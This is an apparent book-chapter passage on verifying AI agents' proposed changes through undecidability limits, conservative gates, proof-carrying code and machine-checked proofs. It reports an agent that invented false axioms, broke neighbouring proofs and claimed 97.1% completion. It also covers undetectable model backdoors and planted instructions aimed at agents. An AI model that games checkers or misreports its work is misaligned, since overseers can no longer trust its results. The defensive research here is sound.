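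Now suppose someone offers the company a perfect checker for one kind of harm, deleting the restore points. Take any program M and any input x, and write this patch:

1. Run M on x in a sandbox with no access to the backups.
2. When M stops, delete everything in /backups/active/.

The patch deletes the restore points if M stops on x, and otherwise never reaches that step. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether M stops on x. Since M and x could be anything, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

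Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, no program can always decide which ones have it. Call the property P, and suppose first that a program that runs forever without output lacks it. Let G be a program that has P. Given a program M and an input x, we can build a program N that runs M on x, discards the result and then runs G on N's own input. If M stops on x, N behaves like G and has P. If M doesn't stop, N runs forever without output and lacks P. A program that could always decide P would therefore again solve the halting problem. If a program that runs forever without output has P, the same argument shows that "lacks P" can't always be decided, and neither can P, because a program that decides one decides the other.

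The theorem shows only that no single method gives the right answer for all programs, and most patches people write are far simpler than the contrived one above. It also doesn't apply to properties of the text, so a rule that checks the text for an address range open to the whole internet can be correct every time. Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could check them all, but even a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, which is too many to check in practice.

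This problem is also unrelated to the case of the two companies with identical inventories, where the gate lacked a fact that anyone could have found by opening the directory. Even a checker given every fact about the code and the disk has no method that always finishes with the right answer.

### Whether a right can leak

A similar limit applies to permissions, even though no one has to analyse any code. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied the kind of permission table that Anderson's reference monitor checks requests against, and added commands that alter it. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out basic operations: adding or removing a right, or creating or deleting a user, program or file. One such command is "if X owns file F, give Y the right to read F".

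Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman called it a leak when a sequence of permitted commands puts a right, such as "delete", into a cell where it doesn't belong. They proved that no method can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given right can leak. Their commands can imitate a computer. The table's cells can hold the contents of the computer's memory, each command can carry out one step of its program, and newly created rows provide more memory when it runs out. If the last step adds the "delete" right, the right leaks exactly when the program stops.

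The question becomes decidable under certain restrictions:

- If no command can create users, programs or files, the table can take only finitely many forms, and a program can search them all, though the search may be very long.
- Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that it is also decidable if each command performs only one basic operation.
- In the take-grant model, which fixes a small set of rules for passing rights along, an algorithm can answer in time proportional to the size of the system.

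Agents that start other agents and hand them permissions naturally fall into the unrestricted case. To make the question answerable, an operator can forbid agents to create accounts, or let them delegate only by fixed rules. Cedar's analysis doesn't answer the question by itself, because it considers one decision at a time. In the to-do application, the owner of a list can add a team to its readers, and Cedar then allows requests that it would have refused before. To find leaks, someone has to analyse both the policies and the commands that alter the data those policies read.

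### What it costs to refuse when in doubt

A gate doesn't have to decide every case, so these theorems don't rule out one that allows the changes it can show are safe and refuses the rest. Such a gate would refuse the patch built from M and x because it couldn't determine what the patch does, but few people would need that patch.

A gate is sound if every change it allows is safe, complete if it allows every safe change, and terminating if it always gives an answer. No gate can have all three properties when safety is undecidable. A conservative gate is sound and terminating, but it refuses some safe changes. A gate that refuses only the changes it can show to be unsafe is complete and terminating, but it allows some unsafe ones.

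Letting the gate run without a time limit doesn't help much. It could simulate a patch and refuse it at the first sign of harm, which would eventually catch every harmful patch, but a harmless patch that keeps running would never be approved. In practice, the operator sets a time limit and decides whether the gate then refuses the patch or lets it through. Box configured its cluster to refuse a request if the controller failed to answer, but the Kubernetes documentation's sample configuration for an image checker lets images through when the checker is down. The same page mentions a "break-glass" note that a user can attach to a request to override a policy in an emergency. Kubernetes does not verify these notes, so an agent could use one itself unless the checker required further evidence.

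Cedar by default denies whatever no policy permits, whereas the basic setup in Open Policy Agent's primer allows whatever no rule denies. Either engine can be configured to do the opposite, but many teams presumably keep the default, in which case Cedar denies an unforeseen kind of change and Open Policy Agent allows it.

A conservative rule would have prevented the backup deletion. Kyverno, another rule engine for Kubernetes, lists one in its *All Policies* that blocks every attempt to run a command inside a container in protected parts of a cluster. Microsoft's *Restrict exec commands on pods* recommends similar restrictions for sensitive containers. Such a rule blocks `rm`, `find` and the interactive shell alike, because it applies whatever the command is. It also blocks an engineer who only wants to read a log during an outage. As a compromise, Box uses a controller that always lets the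 engineer in, marks the container, and replaces it after a set time, one hour in Box's example. This removes unauthorised changes to the container but would not restore files deleted from a separate backup volume.

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, give some idea of how many good results a cautious check can block. Their gate decides whether to accept an AI agent's claim that it has finished a task. They also ran a cautious second checker that could advise but not block. None of the 1,526 claims it rated safe to accept was false. But it also advised blocking 518 claims, and only 2 of them were bad, so with the power to block it would have held up 516 good results. The data are internal and apparently include few real production tasks. Because there were so few bad claims to catch, the lack of false acceptances is also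 weaker evidence of the checker's reliability than it seems.

An operator can make changes easier to check by limiting the form they take. A gate can determine little about an arbitrary shell command, but a request such as "delete backup set 14" has only one possible meaning, and the gate can look up whether set 14 is the last one left. He and Yu's design takes this approach and gives agents no open-ended terminal. Engineers lose some flexibility, and someone has to define each permitted operation in advance. The operator can also require the proposer to supply a proof that the change is safe, so that the gate only has to check the proof.

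### Model weights are the hardest case

None of these methods works well on a new set of weights for an AI model. A rule cannot search the weights for a dangerous command, because they are not text. Tests cover a tiny share of the possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 fragments. Nobody knows a practical way to establish what the model will do on all the untried prompts. Rice's theorem is not really the obstacle, because a model of fixed size always finishes computing its next output.

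Some proofs even show that a search will fail when the trainer is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier. Anyone with the secret key can get whichever decision they want by slightly altering an application, for example by changing the last digits of the loan amount. On ordinary applications, the classifier is as accurate as one trained honestly.

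Their first construction works for any model and relies on digital signatures. In outline, the altered model checks whether the small digits of the input contain a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it flips its decision. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the results would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications cannot produce a new one because, as in the unforgeability game, seeing other signatures does not help an attacker forge another.

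This construction offers no such guarantee against a tester who can read the weights. The second kind does, but only for two simpler types of model: a classifier fitted to random features of the data, and a neural network with one hidden layer. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient method can tell the result from an honest model. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which many cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. For the first type of model, these problems involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the second, the problem is finding a hidden cluster in a random network.

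These results do not show that any existing language model has a backdoor, that honest training produces one, or that a backdoor in a large language model would be undetectable to someone who examines the weights. In 2024, however, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the stronger guarantee to neural networks in general, assuming the trainer can scramble the model with a powerful form of cryptographic obfuscation. Such obfuscation would be far too slow to use on a large model today, and would probably look suspicious.

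Perhaps the better response is to remove backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways of doing so:

- The customer can demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, with random numbers that the trainer did not choose. This suits a trainer who merely supplies computing power. It is much harder if the trainer also supplies the expertise and decides on the procedure.
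- The customer can train the model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor, but the signature-based kind can be built to survive this.
- The customer can add random noise to each input, which blurs the small alterations that trigger the backdoor. The customer needs to know roughly how large those alterations are, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design around it.

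In a further paper in 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues proved that some backdoors can be removed without first being detected, but only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to the tasks people give language models follow such a pattern.

A strictly conservative gate would therefore reject every large model from a trainer the operator doesn't fully trust, and probably most models from trusted trainers too, since nobody can establish what those will do either. Operators who deploy such models anyway accept a risk that no check on the weights can currently rule out, so it matters more to limit what the model can change once it is running.

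## Changes that carry a machine-checked proof

A conservative gate refuses many harmless changes when it has little time to check them. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula published in 1997, moves most of the work to the proposer, who must send a proof that the change meets the owner's conditions.

### How proof-carrying code works

Necula's problem was a computer that receives a program from a stranger and must decide whether to run it. One early use was packet filters, small programs that run inside the kernel and pick out network traffic. The exchange goes like this:

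1. The owner publishes a safety policy in formal logic, such as "the program may read only the packet it receives". The policy also fixes the rules of reasoning that a proof may use.
2. The proposer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The gate works out, from the program's own instructions, what must be true for the policy to hold. If line 12 reads the memory at address x, then x must lie inside the packet whenever line 12 runs. Together, these conditions form the statement that needs a proof.
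4. A proof checker goes through the proof one step at a time. Each step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a permitted rule, and the last step must be the statement from step 3.
5. If every step passes, the program runs. Otherwise the gate rejects it.

Because the gate itself derives the statement to be proved from the program, a proof cannot easily end up attached to the wrong program. If someone later alters the program, the gate derives the statement again from the altered version. If the old proof still establishes that statement, the altered program also obeys the policy.

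Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. For example, the equation 293 × 3,413 = 1,000,009 proves that 1,000,009 is not prime, and anyone can check it with one multiplication. Finding a factor by trying the primes in order takes 62 attempts. For suitably chosen numbers of 600 digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on ordinary computers.

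Rice's theorem rules out a method that judges every program correctly, but checking a proof about a program doesn't require one, because the checker only follows a finite list of steps. The proposer has to find the proof, and may fail to find one even for a harmless change. It then has to simplify the change or give up.

The gate doesn't need to trust the proposer, because it checks the proof itself. If a hijacked agent sends a faulty proof, the checker rejects it, and if the proof is correct, the change meets the policy whatever the agent's motive. A planted sentence that might sway a panel of AI reviewers has no effect on the checker. The owner still has to trust the policy, the program that derives the statement to be proved, the checker and the description of how the machine behaves. The gate also needs to limit the size of proofs, or an attacker could keep it busy with enormous ones.

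### The backup deletion as a Hoare triple

In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced a notation for statements about what a command does:

{P} C {Q}

This means that if the precondition P holds when command C starts, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards.

For the backups, let R be the set of snapshots that staff can restore. Suppose the gate's record shows three of them, a, b and c, all in /backups/active/. The owner requires that at least one restorable snapshot remains. The agent's proposal then becomes:

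{R = {a, b, c}} delete everything in /backups/active/ {R has at least one member}

The usual method is to work backwards from the postcondition. The command removes a, b and c from R. The postcondition therefore holds afterwards exactly when "R without a, b and c" has at least one member beforehand. So the agent must prove:

R = {a, b, c} ⇒ R \ {a, b, c} has at least one member.

R without a, b and c is empty, so the implication is false and has no proof. The gate would reject the change no matter how long the agent searched for a proof, even with help from a better model.

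A narrower request, "delete snapshot a", has a short proof:

1. R = {a, b, c}, by the precondition.
2. R \ {a} = {b, c}, from line 1.
3. {b, c} has at least one member, namely b.

The agent could delete b next by the same argument, but not c after that.

Whether a deletion has a proof depends on what the record shows. If the record showed only that R has at least one member, even deleting a would have no proof, because a might be the last good copy. At the company whose restore points are on another volume, the full deletion would have a proof, provided the record listed those restore points. An inventory that gives only paths, sizes and owners supports neither proof, so the gate would refuse the deletion at both companies. That is inconvenient for the company with the leftovers, but its agent learns what evidence is missing and can ask for a trial restoration.

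A triple also guarantees only the state after the command finishes. An agent could satisfy the postcondition by deleting all three snapshots and then making a new one, which would leave the company with no backup until the new one was complete.

### Three designs for AI agents

Three designs apply this idea to the actions of AI agents, and they prove rather different things. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an agent sends a proof with every action. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reasoning to a solver at the gate and calls the method Executable Proof-Constrained Actions. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes short certificates that need not reveal the data behind them.

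| Design | What a successful check shows | Who does the reasoning | Assumed model of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | Every outcome that the model allows keeps the contract | The agent, or a prover it uses | An action can have many outcomes, and some facts are hidden from the agent |
| Executable Proof-Constrained Actions | At least one outcome satisfies the safety rules | The gate's solver | Each action has exactly one outcome |
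| Certificates of validity | Particular data satisfy a formula | The agent, or a prover it uses | Whatever the supplied data describe |

### Proving that every outcome keeps the contract

Ciliberto and colleagues start from a contract, a list of precise clauses that must hold at every moment. In their running example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

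Each tool that the agent can use comes with a model, written D(i, s, s′). It is true if a call with input i that starts in state s could pass through or end in state s′. The model may include states that never occur in practice, but it must not leave out any that do. For each call, the gate forms a statement about every state s that fits what the agent can see and in which the clauses C hold:

- D(i, s, s′) is true for at least one s′, and
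- for every s′, if D(i, s, s′) is true, then C(s′) is true.

Because s′ includes the states in the middle of a call, an agent with a "restorable backup" clause could not delete all the snapshots and then make a new one. At least one s′ must also exist, because otherwise a request the model doesn't cover would pass automatically. For example, if the model of a deletion tool describes only snapshots numbered 1 to 20 and the agent asks to delete "*", the model contains no outcome for that request, so the claim that every outcome is acceptable would be true simply because there are none.

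Finding a proof takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. Each request therefore specifies a number n, and the proof must still work after up to n runs of a control routine that the gate uses between calls to maintain the contract. For example, a cleanup job may remove one snapshot during each run, but never the last one. If the snapshots are initially a, b and c, the agent can prove that deleting a is safe for n = 1, because at least two snapshots remain when the deletion starts. It can't prove this for n = 2, because a might be the only one left.

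In an example session, the travel agent first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later it tries to follow an emailed instruction to send the passport to an unapproved address. Both calls fail because the statements to be proved are false, so the gate doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the planted instruction.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract whatever the agent does, under four assumptions:

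- The proof checker is sound, so it accepts no proof of a false statement.
- The tool models cover everything the tools can do.
- The control routine starts the contract in a state that meets the clauses and preserves them.
- The gate runs as designed.

None of these concerns the agent. The definitions and proofs are available in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check.

Some clauses need judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties agree beforehand on an expert, which may be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and the gate records its verdict. A proof can then establish that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the hotel suits the family. An owner of backups could have the gate record the result of a trial restoration in the same way, and that result would be firmer evidence than an expert's rating.

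Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to a future evaluation to measure how often an agent could find these proofs in time. They want that evaluation to count completed tasks as well as violations, because a gate that rejects everything would get a perfect score if only violations were counted.

### When a solver's "satisfiable" means safe

In Wu and colleagues' design, the agent sends a structured action such as "transfer 300". A fixed translator turns the action into a formula, and a solver looks for values that satisfy the recorded state, the action and the safety rules together. The action runs if the solver finds such values, and the gate blocks it if none exist. The agent may attach its own proof code, but the gate doesn't rely on it.

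In one test, the daily limit is 500 credits. An agent has already transferred 350 credits that day and asks to transfer another 300. The formula requires the new total to be 650 and also at most 500, which is impossible, so the gate blocks the transfer. A check applied to each transfer separately would have allowed both.

But a satisfiable formula shows only that at least one outcome is safe. Writing D(s, a, s′) for "action a can lead from state s to state s′", the solver has established:

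there is some s′ such that D(s, a, s′) and Safe(s′).

The owner needs:

for every s′, D(s, a, s′) ⇒ Safe(s′).

Suppose each transfer also carries a fee of 0 to 20 credits, which nobody knows in advance. The agent has transferred 350 and asks for another 140, so the new total will be between 490 and 510. A solver can satisfy the formula by choosing a fee of 5, so the gate would allow the transfer. But if the fee turned out to be 15, the total would be 505.

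The backup case would be worse. If the record doesn't show whether snapshot b is readable, the solver can treat it as readable, and the gate would then allow deletion of the only other copy.

The remedy is to have the solver look for trouble. The gate asks whether any values satisfy

D(s, a, s′) and not Safe(s′).

If this formula is unsatisfiable, no unsafe outcome exists within the model. The gate should then check that the action has at least one outcome, for the same reason as in the contracts.

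"Some outcome is safe" and "every outcome is safe" are equivalent when there is exactly one outcome and the formula fixes it completely. Wu and colleagues assume both conditions, so their test is correct within their model. In that model, the next state is a function of the current state and the action, and the gate has the current values of everything the rules mention.

The translation must then specify every value in the next state, and it is easy to miss one. In the transfer example, only an agent with a privilege level of at least 10 may change the daily limit, and this agent has level 1. The published definition of a limit change gives the new limit and keeps the running total, but it doesn't specify the new privilege level. Taken literally, this lets a solver satisfy the rule by choosing a new level of 10. Wu and colleagues' argument uses the old level, and their program apparently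 holds it at 1, so the gap is probably in the write-up rather than the program. But a program missing even one such equation could approve a change it should block.

The gate was tested on 90 cases: 30 attempts to split a large payment, 30 attempts to alter the limit or the agent's privilege, and 30 legitimate payments. The gate made no errors with the five AI models that produced usable results. When an AI model judged the cases instead, accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%, depending on the model. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, not counting the time the agent took to write its request.

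The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks broke the same rules the gate enforced. Wu and colleagues present the tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a representative benchmark. They also acknowledge that the solver can show only that an action breaks none of the written rules.

### Certificates that need not reveal the data

Gabbay's proposal would suit a company that wants to prove something to an outsider without showing its records. For instance, an insurer might require evidence that a restorable backup remains after every deletion, while the company wants to keep its inventory private.

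The method turns a logical condition into an arithmetic expression that is zero if the condition holds and positive if it doesn't. "x = y" becomes (x − y)². "A and B" becomes the sum of the two results, which is zero only if both are. "A or B" becomes their product. A range condition such as "m > 0" counts as 0 if it holds and 1 if it fails.

Suppose the company had n restorable snapshots, deleted d of them and has m left. The insurer's condition, "m = n − d and m > 0", becomes:

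(m − (n − d))² + (0 if m > 0, otherwise 1).

Deleting one of three snapshots gives (2 − 2)² + 0 = 0, so the condition holds. Deleting all three gives (0 − 0)² + 1 = 1, so the condition fails. If the company deleted all three but claimed that one was left, the result would be (1 − 0)² + 0 = 1, which also fails.

A longer calculation needs evidence for its steps as well as its result. Gabbay's example is 2² = 4, computed by repeated multiplication. The table behind the certificate contains columns for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, and each column after the first points to the one it builds on. A table with only the last column fails the check, even though its claim is true, because the step it relies on is missing.

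The company then uses a cryptographic proof system to show that it knows data for which the result is zero. Such systems can be succinct, meaning that the certificate stays short and quick to check even if the calculation was long. They rely largely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points. A checker that compares them at one point, chosen at random from an extremely large set, will almost always detect a false claim. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the insurer learns that the condition holds but nothing else about the data.

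Unlike a Lean proof, a false certificate of this kind can pass with some tiny probability, and its security depends on cryptographic assumptions. More importantly, the certificate covers only the numbers that went into it. A company could invent an inventory with three snapshots and produce a valid certificate about it. To rule this out, the insurer would need the backup service to sign a fingerprint of the real inventory, and the certificate would have to show that it used the same data.

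The certificate also covers only the values in a finite table, whereas a proof under one of Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts covers every outcome that a model allows. An agent could perhaps combine the two by finding an ordinary proof and then issuing a certificate that a checker had accepted it, so that an outsider need not see the proof. Certificates seem most useful where privacy matters or where repeating a long calculation would take too much computation. They would add little to the owner's own gate, which can already see the inventory.

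### How well AI systems now write proofs

Proof-carrying code requires the proposer to supply a proof, and until recently experts had to write most hard proofs by hand. If AI agents can write them, the method becomes much more practical. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark for "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.

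Success rates used to be modest even for writing the proof alone, without the code. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists earlier systems for Coq, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking proofs). One from 2019 proved 12% of about 13,000 theorems. The best systems proved about 48%, on sets of only 100 to 118 theorems.

Kan and colleagues ran their own experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary coding agent with no special training in Coq. The main test was Iris, a framework for proving that programs behave correctly when several threads share memory. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in its four core modules but kept the statements. The agent had no access to the internet or the project's history. After each failed attempt, it received the line where the proof broke, the error message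 and the goal still to be proved, and it could retry up to 30 times.

The agent proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt. Lemmas took 321 seconds on average, and the hardest took 4.7 hours. The agent also proved every lemma in three further collections, including a library of results about regular languages, of which an earlier AI system had proved about one in eight.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library written in Rust that the messaging app Signal depends on. People supplied precise contracts for the library's public functions and a collection of trusted mathematical facts. The system had to invent the intermediate specifications between the two and prove everything, without altering the executable code. It succeeded in 11.4 hours at a cost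 of $467 with Claude Fable 5, and in 62.3 hours at a cost of $857 with Claude Opus 4.8.

| Task | Amount proved | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Iris core, in Coq | All 4,257 lemmas | 380 hours of model time |
| RustBelt (safety of Rust's standard libraries), in Coq | All 217 lemmas | About 43 hours of model time |
| Regular languages, in Coq | All 318 lemmas | Up to 5.8 hours for a single lemma |
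| Part of Iris not yet available in Lean | All 72 lemmas | Under 2 hours |
| Curve25519-dalek, in Rust | Four modules, against fixed contracts | 11.4 hours, $467 |
| chacha20 (an encryption library), in Rust | The portable version | 15 minutes, $4.14 |

The original developers of Curve25519-dalek reported that verifying it took three people five months of focused work. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with their 11.4 hours, which don't include the time people spent writing the contracts, dividing the work into targets and choosing the order. They had also tuned the system on this library, so it could do less well on an unfamiliar one. The saving is probably still large, but nobody has measured it.

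The Coq results also need care, because Iris and its proofs are public and the model may well have seen them in training, though Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differ from the published ones. The 72 Lean lemmas are better evidence because no Lean proofs of them existed, though related Coq proofs did. In all these tests, experts had already broken the theory into manageable lemmas, which is a substantial part of the work. An agent that proposes a new program has to do that itself, as the system for Curve25519-dalek partly did.

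The choice of model matters more for hard proofs. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 short Iris lemmas in one set, though it took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7. It often failed on lemmas that needed proofs of more than about 50 lines, while Opus 4.7 completed some proofs of over 200 lines. An operator who uses a weaker model waits longer and loses the changes it can't prove, but safety is unaffected because every proof must still pass the same checker.

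An agent's claim to have finished is much less reliable than the checker. When Sun and colleagues gave the Curve25519-dalek task to the same model without their supporting software, it ran for 7.4 hours, cost $1,117 and reported that the work was complete. Five compiler errors and two verification errors remained, so a gate that ran the checker would have rejected the result.

### Which changes are within reach

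The easiest cases are operations with a fixed form and a simple effect, such as deleting a numbered snapshot or making a payment within a budget. The proofs take a few lines of arithmetic, or a solver finds the answer in milliseconds. The gate can check many of these operations itself, so a proof from the agent is worth asking for only when the gate can't quickly work out the answer.

That is more often true of program code. AI-written proofs now seem realistic for code whose correct behaviour someone can define exactly, such as encryption or low-level data structures. For chacha20, a published internet standard already described the required output, and Sun and colleagues only had to turn it into formal logic. Changes meant to make a program faster without altering its results are also promising. The old version can serve as the specification, and the agent has to prove that the new one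 always gives the same answer.

A change that needed 50 new lemmas would take about four and a half hours at the average speed of the Iris experiment. That is acceptable for a planned release but too slow for a repair during an attack. The operator could keep a few emergency actions simple enough for the gate to decide by itself.

Other changes can't carry a proof because nobody can write a model that covers their effects. An arbitrary shell command can start any program on the machine, and an outside company may change its service without notice. A proof is possible only if the operator narrows the command or obtains a commitment about what the service can do. Requirements such as "the new page should be easy to use" have no exact form, so a proof can at best show that an agreed judge approved the page.

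Proofs cannot check new model weights any more than rules and tests can. Ciliberto and colleagues' design avoids this problem by requiring a proof about each deletion rather than about the model. The proof must show that a restorable snapshot remains, and this requirement would still apply if the owner replaced the agent's weights.

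## What a proof leaves unverified

Suppose the gate accepts a proof that a restorable snapshot will remain after the agent's deletion, and the company later finds that the surviving snapshot is a year old. The proof was correct, but the owner had required too little. Every result of this kind has the same form:

If the trusted base is correct and the model matches the world, the change meets the specification.

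The trusted base is everything whose failure would void the proof, such as the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. The model is the description of what the tools and their surroundings can do. Write T and M for these two premises, c for the change and S for the specification. The checker has then established

T and M ⇒ c meets S.

To conclude that c is safe, the owner also needs S to exclude every harm that matters. The proof gives no evidence for T or M, or that S excludes all of those harms.

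### A sorting routine that returns nothing

A sorting routine should turn a list such as [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. Suppose the specification requires only that no element of the result be larger than the next. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no elements to be out of order.

If the owner adds that the result must be as long as the input, the routine can still return [0, 0, 0]. If the owner also requires every element of the result to occur in the input, the routine can return [1, 1, 1]. The specification is adequate only when it requires each value to occur exactly as often in the result as in the input.

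A precondition can spoil a specification too. If a sorting specification covers only lists that are already in order, a routine that returns its input unchanged will pass. If the precondition contradicts itself, for instance by requiring a list to have fewer than three elements and more than five, no input satisfies it, and every routine passes with what is called a vacuous proof.

AI-written specifications can allow wrong outputs and exclude valid inputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of both for a routine that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become a capital letter, so a routine that turned "b" into "Q" would pass. The precondition excludes valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepts this specification, and it also accepts one that requires nothing. *Re:Form* (2025) shows AI-written postconditions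 that end in "or true", so they are always true.

### When the same AI writes the specification and the proof

If one AI writes both the program and its specification, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. An agent that mistakes the restore points in /backups/active/ for half-made files could specify "delete only files in /backups/active/", correctly prove that its command does so, and delete the restore points. Training that rewards finished proofs could also favour specifications that are easy to meet.

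A model that derives a specification from existing code can copy the code's mistakes, as *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) warns. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. In a small share of cases, the verifier would have accepted the incorrect program. More than half of the specifications in these cases followed the faulty code, and the rest were too loose. For GPT-5.5, the figure for following the code was 82%.

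Other measurements vary widely, partly because they concern different tasks:

- A GPT-5.2 agent translated 227 graduate-level mathematical statements into the proof language Lean. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, cite the result: 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% said what the original did. About a third of the statements that compiled were therefore wrong.
- *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) had models add checks to correct programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.89 for valid syntax and 0.63 for checks that held on correct runs, but only 0.26 for checks strong enough to reject faulty versions.
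- *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. That result comes from early work, when GPT-4 was the strongest model compared.

Ordinary tests can expose a weak specification. The verifier has to derive each test's expected answer from the specification alone, which it can't do if the specification allows several answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used such tests on 110 programs. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a different postcondition on each attempt. The routine verified against all of them, but the tests revealed which were wrong. Four of the 110 programs had a precondition that was too weak or a postcondition that was too strong. The model corrected all four after further tests with assertions that should fail.

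An AI can safely write some specifications without this scrutiny. For example, the AI system that Sun and colleagues used on the cryptographic library wrote only the intermediate specifications, not the public contracts. If an intermediate specification is too weak, the proof of a public contract fails. If it is false, its own proof fails. This happened once during the run, and the agent corrected the specification. So people need to review only the outermost contracts and the facts that the proofs assume.

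Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a contract does not correct mistakes in what it specifies. They suggest reviewed templates for recurring operations such as payments, which would at least save each owner from writing a contract from scratch.

### How an agent faked its proofs

Even with a good specification, an agent may find ways to make the checker report success without a proof. Sun and colleagues discovered this in an early trial. They removed the proofs from a finished verification of the library, leaving 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. The prompt told the agent not to invent axioms (statements the checker accepts without proof) and not to break other modules.

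After 52 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that it had completed 97.1% of the verification. An audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had invented and that 5 others had caused proofs in neighbouring modules to fail. Ten of the 11 axioms were false for some inputs. Under one axiom, any bytes counted as the correct compressed form of any point on the curve.

A program enforced the rule against changing the specification, and that rule held through all 451 rounds of work. The agent broke the two rules that existed only in the prompt. It apparently could have done better, because in a fresh session the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

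Sun and colleagues then built eight gates to enforce such rules. *Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) describes similar gates for a project in which strangers contribute proofs written by their own AI agents. Che and colleagues' tool, ProofPatch, adds a record of what human reviewers have approved.

| Route to a false success | Sun and colleagues | Choir | ProofPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a placeholder instead of a proof | Accepts a module only when none remain | Blocks it, unless the contributor declares that the task has been split up | Treats a placeholder as a forbidden axiom |
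| Invent an axiom | Forbids new axiom names and freezes the axiom files | Forbids new axioms | Allows only Lean's three standard axioms by default |
| Weaken the statement | Requires the same text as at the start | Compares meaning in Lean, but only text in Isabelle and Rocq | Compares meaning for every locked statement |
| Redefine a term in the statement | Freezes the definitions | Follows definitions in Lean, and relies on review elsewhere | Blocks changes to locked definitions and reopens earlier reviews |
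| Break another module | Rechecks every edited file | Rebuilds the project from source | Rechecks the file |

Choir rebuilds the proof on GitHub's machines from a fresh copy of the source, so it doesn't rely on a contributor's own report of success. Its weak point is the text comparison for Isabelle and Rocq, two other proof assistants. A contributor can leave a theorem's text unchanged and add a contradictory assumption elsewhere in the file. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the contributor could then prove a false theorem. Qi and Weber rely on reviewers to notice the added assumption.

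Sun and colleagues' axiom gate compares only the names of axioms. By itself it would miss an axiom whose content changed under the same name, so they also freeze the files. Another gate counts the constructs that make the verifier skip a proof, and rejects any round in which the count rises. If the code already contained one, an agent could apparently remove it and add another somewhere more useful without raising the count. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gates stop only the tricks they were written to catch.

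One of the eight gates has little to do with safety. It stops the agent from copying the original proof out of the project's history. Copying would spoil an experiment, but a copied proof is as good as a new one for the owner.

### Definitions that change after review

Suppose a reviewer approves the theorem "at least one restorable snapshot remains", where "restorable" means that a trial restoration succeeded. An agent later redefines "restorable" to mean that the file exists. The theorem's text is unchanged and its proof may still pass, but the reviewer's approval no longer applies because it was for a different claim.

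ProofPatch deals with this by storing a fingerprint of the theorem and everything its meaning depends on. Write F(d) for a hash of the content of an item d, which is a theorem's statement or a definition, and u₁, …, u_k for the names of the definitions it uses directly. To get the full fingerprint R(d), the tool hashes this list:

F(d), u₁, R(u₁), …, u_k, R(u_k).

Each definition's hash includes the hashes of the definitions it depends on, so a change at any depth alters R(d). The tool then returns the approval to the reviewer for a new review. It computes the hashes after Lean has expanded all notation, so a formatting change doesn't trigger a new review.

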